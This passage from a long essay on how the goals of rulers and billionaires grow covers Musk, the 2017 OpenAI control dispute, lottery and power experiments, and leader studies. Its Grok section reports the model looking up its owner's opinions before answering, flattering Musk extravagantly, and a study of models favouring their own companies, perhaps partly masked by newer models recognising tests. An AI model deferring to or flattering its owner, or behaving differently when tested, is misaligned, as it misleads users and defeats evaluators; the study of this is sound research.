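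Musk replies that his companies are philanthropy, if philanthropy means love of humanity. This is a reasonable point about Tesla, which pushed the rest of the car industry towards electric cars. But someone who counts his own businesses as philanthropy can spend all his money on them and still think of himself as generous.

He explained his purchase of Twitter, which he renamed X, in similar terms. In April 2022 he said civilisation needed a public platform that people trusted, and that he did not care about the economics. In 2024 he spent about 0.1 percent of his wealth on helping Donald Trump and other Republicans win. Trump then put him in charge of cutting federal spending through a new body called the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE.

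Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion. When he left in May 2025, DOGE claimed to have saved $175 billion, and reporters found many errors in its published list of savings. He had helped to close USAID, the agency that paid for much of the world's food aid and HIV treatment, and boasted of feeding it "into the wood chipper". Health researchers projected millions of deaths if the aid cuts continued, while Musk denied that a pause in funding had killed anyone. He later called DOGE only somewhat successful and said he would not do it again.

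Musk's authority in government depended entirely on the president, and the two fell out within days of Musk's departure. His government role also put his older goals at some risk. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), SpaceX's filing shows how his outside involvements, including DOGE, could threaten the company's government business.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

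OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By the summer of 2017 its founders, including Musk, had agreed that they would need billions of dollars for computing and that a for-profit company could raise it, but they could not agree on who would control the company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and added its own commentary, so the emails are better evidence than the commentary.

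Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to OpenAI, to own more than half of the company. OpenAI also reports that he said he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In an email of 13 September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though this would change quickly. He proposed that the board grow to 12 or 16 members and that he appoint four of them. On a board of 16, that would leave him with a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else on the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

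The promise was weaker than it looked, because adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could have blocked an addition, so the four Musk appointed could have kept the board small and left him in control of it.

A week later, two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and to Sam Altman, the fourth person in the negotiation, that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things at least as well as people can. Musk had said that he did not want to control it, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how important absolute control was to him. He had also argued that their ability to leave was a check on him. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter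 much more than any individual who left. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead.

They also had doubts about Altman. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed, and how AGI related to his political goals.

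Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic change. He proposed merging it into Tesla, and left in February.

### The lawsuit

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. In a court filing that OpenAI has quoted and disputed, his lawyers argued that Brockman's private diary from November 2017 showed that the founders "secretly had other plans". OpenAI says Musk knew about the plans and had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he controlled it. He had registered one in September 2017.

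The emails partly support both sides. Musk accepted a for-profit OpenAI while he expected to run it, but his last angry email described roughly what he later accused the others of doing.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, a nine-person jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, according to DW.

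### How many votes he wants

Musk used the figure of 25 percent again at Tesla. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes, enough to give him influence but still let shareholders overrule him. He owned about 13 percent and feared that activist investors could remove him. In October 2025 he asked investors whether they could oust him after he built an "enormous robot army" (Finviz, *2 Big Highlights From Tesla's Q3 Earnings Call*). He said he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, but not control. He also wanted shareholders to be able to fire him "if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025).

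The difference between holding 13 and 25 percent of the shares is moderate. If every share voted, outvoting a holder of 13 percent would take about 57 percent of the other votes, and outvoting a holder of 25 percent would take two-thirds. Two shareholder advisory firms opposed the pay plan that would give Musk the extra shares, and he called them "corporate terrorists". More than 75 percent of the votes cast that November favoured the plan.

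Electrek (2025) noticed that Musk started to say "control" before changing it to "strong influence", and that he left out his usual argument about making AI safe. A slip on a conference call is weak evidence, and he had warned about AI for more than ten years by then. The voting power he accepted at SpaceX is better evidence. The company told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

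SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so nobody else has the power to fire Musk from the company that develops Grok if he goes insane. In his defence, founders of other technology companies hold similar shares, and he has long worried that ordinary investors would be too impatient for Mars. But in both 2017 and 2025, he said a quarter of the votes would be enough for him at a company building very powerful AI. Sutskever and Brockman had predicted that he would keep absolute control of a different company despite intending not to, and their prediction fits this one well.

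### Grok and its owner

Musk describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", but he has had it changed when he disliked its answers. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his main worries (WUSF, 2025).

The *New York Times* tested how much such changes affected Grok by asking it 41 political questions under different versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model before every conversation (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By July 2025 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025), so Musk could push Grok towards his opinions, but not very precisely.

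That same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, shows the model searching for Musk's posts on the subject, reasoning that his stance could provide context, and answering "Israel". Another user, however, saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments instead.

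The system prompt told Grok to look for sources on all sides and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said this was not the policy it wanted, and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

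In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It ranked him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, and said in one post that it would vaporise Slovakia to save his brain. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning users had tricked the model into it. Some probably had, but The Daily Beast points out that many of the questions were open-ended. Posts with the praise disappeared, and Grok stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people, according to Moore.

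This praise embarrassed Musk, so Grok was not simply doing what he wanted. An AI can favor its owner without serving him well. If xAI's explanation of the July searches is right, a model can start to defer to its owner merely because it can identify him. A company that wanted an impartial model would have to test for this deference and train against it.

The best recent test looked at whether AI models favour their own companies, rather than the companies' owners. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 of those companies' models. Other models then scored how favourable each response was. Because every company's models discussed the same stories, the study could allow for some stories being worse than others and some models being kinder in general. On its bias scale, 1 would mean that a model was as favourable as possible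 to its own company and as harsh as possible to the others, and 0 would mean no bias.

xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most favourable responses, Grok 4.3 read an article about the searches for Musk's posts and dismissed them as "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed.

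At each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model showed the least. That could be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias, had caused it by accident, or had done neither. For Grok, the record of 2025 suggests both intent and accident, since Musk openly ordered some changes and others seem to have surprised xAI.

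### What an observer could have predicted in 2010

In 2010 Musk was not yet a billionaire, but most of his later goals were already public. Anyone who believed him could have predicted that he would put new money into rockets and electric cars. His finances were stronger evidence for this than anything he said, because he had already put everything he had into both. The same evidence suggested that he would never spend much of a fortune on comfort, and that he would not stop making money once he had a comfortable sum, which Carnegie had planned to do.

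There were also signs that he would want control. PayPal's board had replaced him as chief executive in 2000 while he was travelling. At Tesla he had helped push out one of the founders, and he took over as chief executive in 2008. A careful observer might have expected him to seek enough votes that nobody could remove him again.

Hardly anyone could have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter, or predicted his role in the 2024 election and DOGE. He posted his first tweet in June 2010, and his early political donations were small and went to both parties. His move into AI was almost as hard to predict. Musk has said that as a student he thought AI would be one of the things that most affected humanity's future, but he said this after he had become known for worrying about it.

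A very perceptive observer might have noticed that Musk justified his main ventures by appealing to the future of civilisation, and guessed that with more money he would find other threats to it and try to deal with them himself. That guess would have been correct, but nobody could have inferred from it that he would count a foreign aid agency among those threats.

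## People given money or power by chance

Musk, Carnegie and Mao spent years gaining their wealth or power, and kings' families prepared them for the throne from childhood, so they may well want different things from other people. Researchers have also studied people who got money or power largely by luck, such as lottery winners, people who unexpectedly received $10,000, and students randomly put in charge of other students. None of them had anything close to a ruler's wealth or power, but few had sought what they received.

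### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". People chose among imaginary lotteries that were all equally easy to win. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that this was meant to keep them from thinking about the work or crime it might take to get rich. The prizes started at 10,000 dollars and increased tenfold at each step to 100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

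In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose 10 million dollars or less. In India and Russia, most chose 1 million or less. Between 8 and 39 percent of people in each country chose the 100 billion. Those who did tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence more than others.

This supports the first half of the diminishing-returns argument, that people's wants for themselves level off, but fits less well with the second half. Anyone who chose 10 million dollars over an equally likely 100 billion, and had even a slight concern for others that never levelled off, should have taken the larger prize, kept 10 million and given away the rest. Perhaps most people didn't think of this because the question was about their own ideal life. Others may have expected so much money to bring trouble. *Do people believe that you can have too much money?* (Haesevoets,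 Dierckx and Van Hiel, 2022) reports five studies of imaginary lottery wins, in which the happiness people expected rose with the jackpot up to a point and then fell.

The people who took the 100 billion were more likely than the rest to say they would use it to help others. But they ranked helping others no higher among their values than the rest did. Some of them probably wanted the money for philanthropy and others for power, and the survey doesn't show which were which.

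Hypothetical answers are also weak evidence because answering doesn't commit people to anything, and they may not know what they would want. Someone who has never had 10 million dollars can't be sure they would stop there. Carnegie, at 33, badly misjudged how much he would want.

Data on what people already own partly address this objection. The economist Richard Easterlin used an American survey from 1975 to 1991 to argue that people's wants keep pace with their incomes, so that they always want about two more things than they have. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the survey using all 11,865 respondents instead of the selected groups Easterlin used. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants.

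However, the survey asked about only ten goods, such as a second car, a holiday home and travel. Journal reviewers objected to the short list, and Bain replies in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that nobody minded when Easterlin used it. That is a fair complaint about the reviewers, but a person could have all ten and still want a monument or control of a company. Bain also points out that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, which is better evidence because money can buy things that aren't on the list.

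### What Swedish lottery winners did

Chance decides who wins a large lottery prize, so researchers can compare big winners with other players of the same lottery and be fairly confident that the money caused any difference between them.

The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 lottery players in 2016, some of them more than 20 years after their draw. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly 230,000 dollars). According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, these big winners were more satisfied with their lives than the other players, even more than a decade after winning. They were also slightly happier, but that difference could have been due to chance. The money made them more content with their finances, but not with their health, friends or families.

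In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that lottery winners kept working, but their earnings fell modestly as soon as they won and stayed lower. The researchers estimate that an extra 100 dollars of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by about 17 dollars for a person aged 20 and 4 dollars for a person aged 60. A prize of 230,000 dollars would therefore reduce lifetime earnings by about 39,000 dollars for the younger person and 9,000 dollars for the older one.

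Lindqvist and his colleagues found no evidence for the popular belief that lottery winners waste their money. Most winners still had a significant part of the prize ten years later. Billionaires also keep most of what they gain, but the similarity may not mean much, because a prize of $230,000 is only a few years' pay and a sensible person would save a good deal of it for retirement. Few of these winners were rich enough to test Carroll's idea that people want wealth for its own sake.

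### Ten thousand dollars to spend in three months

During the COVID-19 pandemic, an anonymous wealthy couple gave 10,000 dollars to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, had recruited the recipients on Twitter for a mysterious experiment without mentioning money. Some thought the offer was a scam.

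Dwyer, Dunn and colleagues report in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* that people spent an average of more than 6,400 dollars in ways that benefited others, including nearly 1,700 dollars in donations to charity. The researchers had told half to post their spending on Twitter and half to keep it private. They expected the first group to be more generous, but the two groups were about equally generous. Big Think reports that the public group gave 23 percent to charity and the private group 15 percent, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of reputation on donations.

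The 6,400 dollars includes anything that benefited another person, even dinner with friends, according to Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024). Donations are therefore a better measure of concern for strangers. People donated 17 percent of the money, far more than the roughly 2 percent of after-tax income that Americans usually give. Dunn thinks it mattered that the money was itself a gift, because being treated generously may have made people more generous. People who follow TED on Twitter may also be unusually interested in doing good.

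These people are hard to compare with billionaires because they had to spend the whole gift within three months and could not save or invest any of it. Billionaires save or invest most of their income, whereas the experiment shows how people divide money between themselves and others when they can't keep it.

The gifts did support the idea that money matters less to people who already have plenty. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, found that recipients became happier than a control group who got no money. They estimated that the couple's $2 million produced 225 times as much happiness as it would have if the couple had kept it. That multiple depends on guesses about how much happier the couple would have been, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

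### Bigger prizes and richer givers

In a Spanish experiment, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021, *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*) varied the amount of money that students might win. They asked the students to commit part of the prize to charity before they knew whether they had won or what their chances were.

| Prize | Average donation | Share of the prize | Students who promised more than half |
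|---|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | 2.40 euros | 48 percent | 37 percent |
| 100 euros | 26 euros | 26 percent | between the other two |
| 1,000 euros | 220 euros | 22 percent | 4 percent |

The students gave more as the prize grew, but a smaller share of it. Only about 2 percent promised to give away the whole 1,000 euros, although giving everything is common in experiments with small sums. About a fifth gave nothing, whether the prize was 5 or 1,000 euros. The 100-euro group took part online during the first week of Spain's lockdown, so the middle row is less comparable with the others.

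If the diminishing-returns argument is right, the share given away should rise with wealth, and here it fell. But 1,000 euros was about a month's pay for a young person in Spain, and these students still had plenty to spend it on. The argument could hold for people with much more money.

For *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy recruited Dutch people with at least 1 million euros in the bank and gave each of them 100 euros to divide with a person on a low income, who had to accept the split. The millionaires gave away 71 percent on average, compared with the usual 28 percent or so in games of this kind. They were more generous to a recipient who had no say than to one who could punish a mean offer by rejecting it, so fear of punishment can't explain what they gave.

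For a millionaire, 100 euros is at most 0.01 percent of their money. A millionaire who gave away all 100 euros fits the diminishing-returns formula, but by the same formula they should already have given away everything else they didn't need. People in these games seem to treat the money as separate from their own, perhaps because the researcher has just handed it to them and asked how much they will share. The game is good evidence that rich people can be generous to a stranger, but we can't infer much from it about what they will do with the rest of their money.

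### Leaders who could pay themselves

The best-known experiment on power gained by chance is one of the least reliable. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison at Stanford University and chose at random which students would be guards. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days. In 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had told the guards a good deal about how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

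Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran a more controlled test with real money. They randomly appointed some business students in Switzerland as leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. The followers had no say and never learned who their leader was. A leader could keep the standard payments, share more equally, or take more for themselves. Taking more made the group poorer overall, because the followers lost 6 points for every 5 the leader took.

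In the first study, 162 leaders each made one choice. Some had one follower and others had three, and some had an extra option that was much more selfish. Of the leaders with one follower and no extra option, 39 percent chose selfishly. The figure was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the extra option, and 78 percent with both.

In the second study, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish choice, and the researchers announced this result before the game. Then 168 students became leaders and made 15 decisions in three stages. All started with one follower. A randomly chosen 72 got two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. The table shows what these 72 leaders could choose, except for the more equal option. A hundred points were worth about 2 dollars.

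| Stage and choice | Leader's points | Each follower's points | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: standard, one follower | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| 1: selfish | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| 2: standard, three followers | 100 | 70 | 310 |
| 2: selfish | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| 3: very selfish | 250 | 10 | 280 |

Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Throughout the last two stages, 47 percent of those who stayed at the lowest level of power kept to this standard, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

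The students had also filled in a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but as their power grew, their selfish choices increased about as much as other people's did. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power. That is slightly too strong, since honest leaders started out less selfish, and 168 leaders may be too few to detect a modest protective effect. Still, how honest people behaved with little power did not reliably predict how they would behave with more. Leaders with high testosterone became more selfish than others when they gained power, but the researchers did not assign testosterone at random, so something related to it could be responsible.

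### Changed by power, or only tempted?

Because the researchers chose the leaders at random, the results can't be due to selfish people seeking power. But the results don't show that power changed anyone's character. A leader who took 150 extra points in the third stage might have done so in the first stage if that option had existed. The estimated chance that a leader who gained power chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when they got more followers, and then to 39 percent when the very selfish option appeared. Most of the increase therefore came when leaders could gain more by being selfish.

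Having more followers also made selfishness easier to excuse. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to leaders who raid public funds. A ruler who takes a billion dollars from 35 million people costs each of them about 29 dollars.

Older experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked students to supervise workers who, unknown to the students, did not exist. Some students could change the workers' pay or dismiss them, while others could only persuade them. The students with more power gave more orders, thought less of the workers' performance and were less interested in meeting them. The workers' output was the same in both groups, so power seems to have changed how the students judged it.

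Other studies found that the effect depended on the person. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) seated some students in a professor's chair to make them feel powerful, then let them divide tedious tasks between themselves and someone else. Students who generally cared about other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who saw relationships as exchanges left more for the other person. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more self-interested if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves. These findings support the view that power reveals character, but they conflict somewhat with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders.

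Much of this literature is weak. Many experiments asked people only to imagine having power or remember a time when they had it. Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that such exercises made people worse at taking another person's point of view. Ten years later, a project called Many Labs 3 repeated one of those experiments at 20 universities and did not find the effect. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap studied 42 people and reported that holding an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people in 2015. The participants felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change.

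Experiments with real money and random assignment deserve more weight. They support the modest conclusion that many ordinary people will break a rule they have just endorsed when breaking it earns them more and nobody can stop them. For someone deciding whether to give a person power, it may not matter much whether the power would change that person or only tempt them.

### How far these sums are from a ruler's means

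An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The table compares the real sums in these studies with $1 trillion, about the size of Musk's fortune.

| Study | Approximate sum | Orders of magnitude below 1 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Large Swedish lottery prizes | 230,000 dollars or more | 6 to 7 |
| Cash gifts | 10,000 dollars | 8 |
| Largest Spanish prize | 1,000 euros | 9 |
| Millionaires' sharing game | 100 euros | 10 |
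| Swiss leaders' average earnings in the second study | 59 dollars | 10 |

Only the survey of ideal lives asked about sums close to a ruler's, and its prizes were imaginary.

We can learn little by extending the trend in the Spanish results to much larger sums. Students gave away 26 percent of 100 euros and 22 percent of 1,000. If the share kept falling at that rate with every tenfold increase, people would give away about 8 percent of a billion euros. Extending the steeper fall between 5 and 1,000 euros gives about 3 percent. Real billionaires give away between 4 and 8 percent of their income, but the match is probably luck, because a billionaire already has everything a student might want to buy with 1,000 euros.

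The gap in power is at least as large. The Swiss students each led at most three followers, and the most harm they could do to one of them in a single round was to take about 1.20 dollars. Mohammed bin Salman rules about 35 million people and can imprison them. But the students were freer than most kings in one way, because their followers could not refuse, protest or leave. In that respect, the owner of an obedient AI might be more like one of these students than like Louis XIV, who needed nobles to help him raise taxes.

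## What the cases share: goals that grew, goals that levelled off, and what was foreseen

The table covers only rulers and very rich people, because lottery winners and students in experiments never had enough money or power to show which of their goals would have kept growing.

| Person or group | Spending on comfort | Goals that kept growing | What limited them | What people foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
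| European kings, 1500–1800 | Versailles cost under 2 percent of revenue | Glory, territory | Rivals, and what subjects would pay | Royal upbringing pointed to war, but not to which king would fight most |
| Frederick II | Small beside his army | Territory, the army | Austria, France and Russia | Voltaire expected tolerance, rightly, and peace, wrongly |
| Leopold II | A palace for 30 million francs | Colonies, land, monuments | Foreign and Belgian pressure | Belgian politicians knew he wanted a profitable colony |
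| Mao Zedong | Villas, a pool, a private train | Remaking society, personal supremacy | Famine, and finally his death | Peng Dehuai saw the Great Leap failing before most of the deaths |
| Bhutan's fourth king | A log cottage | Development, a single national culture | His own decision to step down | Mathou expected more reform in 1999, but less than came |
| Mohammed bin Salman | 1.3 billion dollars on three purchases | Control, new cities | Money and engineering | German intelligence warned in 2015 of a rash foreign policy |
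| Andrew Carnegie | A castle and a 64-room house | Wealth until 65, then giving | Age, and how fast he could give | At 33 he foresaw the giving, but not three more decades of business |
| Giving Pledge signers of 2010 | Probably a small part of their income | Wealth, and for a few of them giving | Little, until they died | Buffett foresaw that he would give nearly everything, but not who would get it |
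| Elon Musk | A small rented house, a private jet | Mars, AI, control of his companies | Little at SpaceX; the president, in government | Two OpenAI founders predicted in 2017 that he would keep control |

In nearly every case, people spent a small share of their available means on comfort. Leopold may be the exception, since the palace at Laeken could have used as much as two-fifths of the Crown Domain's estimated revenue. But a royal palace is partly a monument, and the domain was not his only income.

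### A small share is not a satisfied want

Spending a small share of a fortune on something doesn't prove that the want for it has levelled off. Suppose someone's spending on comfort rises tenfold whenever their wealth rises a hundredfold. With 100 million dollars they spend 1 million a year, with 10 billion they spend 10 million, and with 1 trillion they spend 100 million. Their yearly spending on comfort has fallen from 1 percent of the fortune to 0.01 percent, but the amount has kept rising.

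To tell whether someone's spending on comfort has levelled off, we need to see the same person at two levels of wealth. Buffett's did, since he stayed in the house he had bought in 1958 while his fortune grew past 150 billion dollars. Musk's probably did too, because he sold his mansions when he was already very rich. For Louis XIV we know only the share of his revenue that he spent, and with twice the revenue he might have built a second Versailles. Jeff Bezos and Mohammed bin Salman each reportedly paid about half a billion dollars for a yacht, which hardly anyone with only one billion would do. Their spending on comfort seems to have kept rising, though much more slowly than their wealth.

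When the goal is comfort, the distinction hardly affects where the rest of the money goes. It matters more for goals that look small because there is little to buy. Musk spent about 0.1 percent of his wealth on the 2024 elections, but he may have wanted far more influence than campaign spending can buy. Billionaires' spending on ageing research is an equally poor guide to how much they want to live longer.

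Some goals may also seem to have levelled off when outside circumstances stopped the person from pursuing them. Mohammed bin Salman ran short of money for The Line, and Leopold lost the Congo under pressure. Bhutan's king and Carnegie are the clearest cases of people who chose to stop pursuing power or wealth.

### How regularly each goal grew

The goal of control grew most regularly, followed by rank and glory, then legacy. Among the few people with a strong ideology, serving it absorbed the most wealth and power. The goal of helping others varied enormously between people, and comfort came last. Longer life can't be ranked until money can buy more of it. This order is a judgement based on nine rows, several of which describe whole groups, so the middle could easily be wrong.

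Mao, Mohammed bin Salman and Musk all gathered more control over time. Carnegie broke a union to keep control of his steelworks, and many Giving Pledge signers have given mainly to foundations they run. Spending records understate how much people want control, because keeping it can require almost no spending. A founder, for example, can keep it by not selling shares. It is hard to say how many of these people wanted control for its own sake, because control helps with nearly every other goal. Musk says he needs it for Mars, and Mao would have said he needed it for the revolution. The clearest exceptions are Bhutan's king, who gave up most of his power, and MacKenzie Scott, who lets charities decide how to use the money she gives them.

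European kings kept wanting more rank and glory as long as they had rivals to beat. Frederick is a partial exception, because he seems to have cared less about glory as he grew older. The desire for a legacy is hard to separate from both the desire for glory and generosity. Leopold's triumphal arch was of little use to anyone, but Carnegie's libraries lent people books as well as carrying his name.

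Mao is the strongest case of someone driven by ideology, and he applied his to the whole of Chinese society. Musk's wish to settle Mars could take just as many resources, though so far he has mostly spent investors' money and his own on it. Great harm doesn't require ideology. Leopold seems to have had no grand theory of how the Congolese should live, but his agents took hostages to force people to supply rubber.

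Carnegie, Buffett, Feeney and Scott show that concern for others can lead people to give away most of a fortune, but billionaires as a group give away only 4 to 8 percent of their income. Rulers tended to be generous when it meant giving up little power, as with Frederick's religious toleration and the Saudi reforms for women. The main exception is again Bhutan's king, who gave up his power through his reforms, although he had done nothing comparable for the ethnic Nepalis in the south.

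So the kind of goal predicts fairly well what happens to people's pursuit of comfort, but poorly what they pursue instead, because people with similar means chose steel, libraries, rockets and wars.

### Aims, methods and people in the way

Most of these people used their power to pursue aims they already had. Frederick planned to enlarge Prussia and Leopold planned to acquire a colony years before either had the means. Musk was building rockets and electric cars before he was a billionaire. An observer who knew these aims could have made a good guess at the general direction of what they did later.

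Methods were much harder to predict because they depended on events outside anyone's control. An emperor's unexpected death gave Frederick his chance to take Silesia, and the invention of the pneumatic tyre made wild rubber valuable enough that people took hostages to get it. Musk could cut federal agencies only because his candidate won an election and gave him the job.

How they treated people who stood in the way was somewhat easier to predict than their methods, if judged by their earlier conduct instead of their stated principles. Carnegie defended unions in print six years before he helped break one, and Frederick condemned conquest in the year he invaded Silesia. But Mao's party had killed one critic, Wang Shiwei, long before Mao purged Peng Dehuai, and Bhutan had tightened its citizenship laws before it drove people out. Leopold had admired the profits of forced cultivation in Java.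 These were warnings of the kind of harm that might follow, but nobody could have predicted from them how many people would die.

Almost all of this was reconstructed after the event. Only a few forecasts from the time are specific enough to check. The German agency and Musk's co-founders at OpenAI were fairly accurate, Mathou foresaw the direction of change in Bhutan but not its extent, and Voltaire was wrong about peace.

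### What a leader's background predicts

Larger samples better show how far anyone can predict a leader's conduct. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They looked at which leaders started militarised disputes, in which one country threatens or uses force against another. They controlled for the country's strength, its type of government and whether anyone had recently challenged it.

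| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12 percent |
| Military service with combat | 13 percent |
| Former rebel | 17 percent |
| Military service without combat | 18 percent |
| Former rebel who also served without combat | 24 percent |

Horowitz and Stam reason that soldiers who never fought are comfortable with force but have not learned how much harm it does. Rebellions usually fail, so rebels who survive to govern are likely to be unusually willing to take risks.

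Countries might also choose such leaders because they expect trouble. To test this, the study looked separately at leaders who took over by the normal procedure after a predecessor died of natural causes. Those who had served without seeing combat still had more disputes. The group included hardly any former rebels, so the study couldn't test this explanation for them.

These differences are sizeable, but they wouldn't support confident predictions about one person. Even a leader in the riskiest group started no dispute in about three years out of four. Over a long reign, the base rate matters more than the differences between groups. If the chance were the same every year and each year were independent, the chance of starting at least one dispute in ten years would be 72 percent for a leader with no military service and 94 percent for a leader in the riskiest group. The whole model scored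 about 0.2 for disputes and 0.14 for wars on a standard measure of fit, where 1 means perfect prediction.

*What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016), a summary of the researchers' book *Why Leaders Fight*, adds that a leader's appetite for risk has a much larger effect in an autocracy than in a democracy. It also acknowledges that backgrounds are imperfect predictors. Jimmy Carter, for example, served in the US Navy without seeing combat but was far from the most aggressive American president. Mao, a former rebel, fits the pattern, but Mohammed bin Salman doesn't, because he had no military service when he began the war in Yemen.

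Other researchers have linked leaders' conduct to their values and tolerance of risk. But H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-10* (2019) points out that many factors can each matter somewhat and still leave much undetermined.

### Growth after a leader dies

Economic growth is a useful test of how much individual leaders matter, because countries have measured it for decades. But a failing economy can bring down a leader, so a change of leader may be a result of poor growth, not its cause. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

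They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, which should not have happened if leaders made no difference. The variance of the changes was 31 percent above what chance would produce. From this they estimate that replacing a leader with one a standard deviation better raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy about 16 percent larger after ten years.

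The effect came from the 29 autocrats, for whom the estimate was 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases without political parties and undetectable in the fifteen with them. These groups are small, but the result agrees with the evidence from European monarchies, where a ruler's ability mattered much less under a strong parliament.

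Jones and Olken found no general tendency for economic growth to improve or worsen after a leader died. How long the leader had ruled didn't predict the change either, which is some evidence against the idea that rulers steadily get worse with time in office. But a ruler could become crueller without slowing economic growth.

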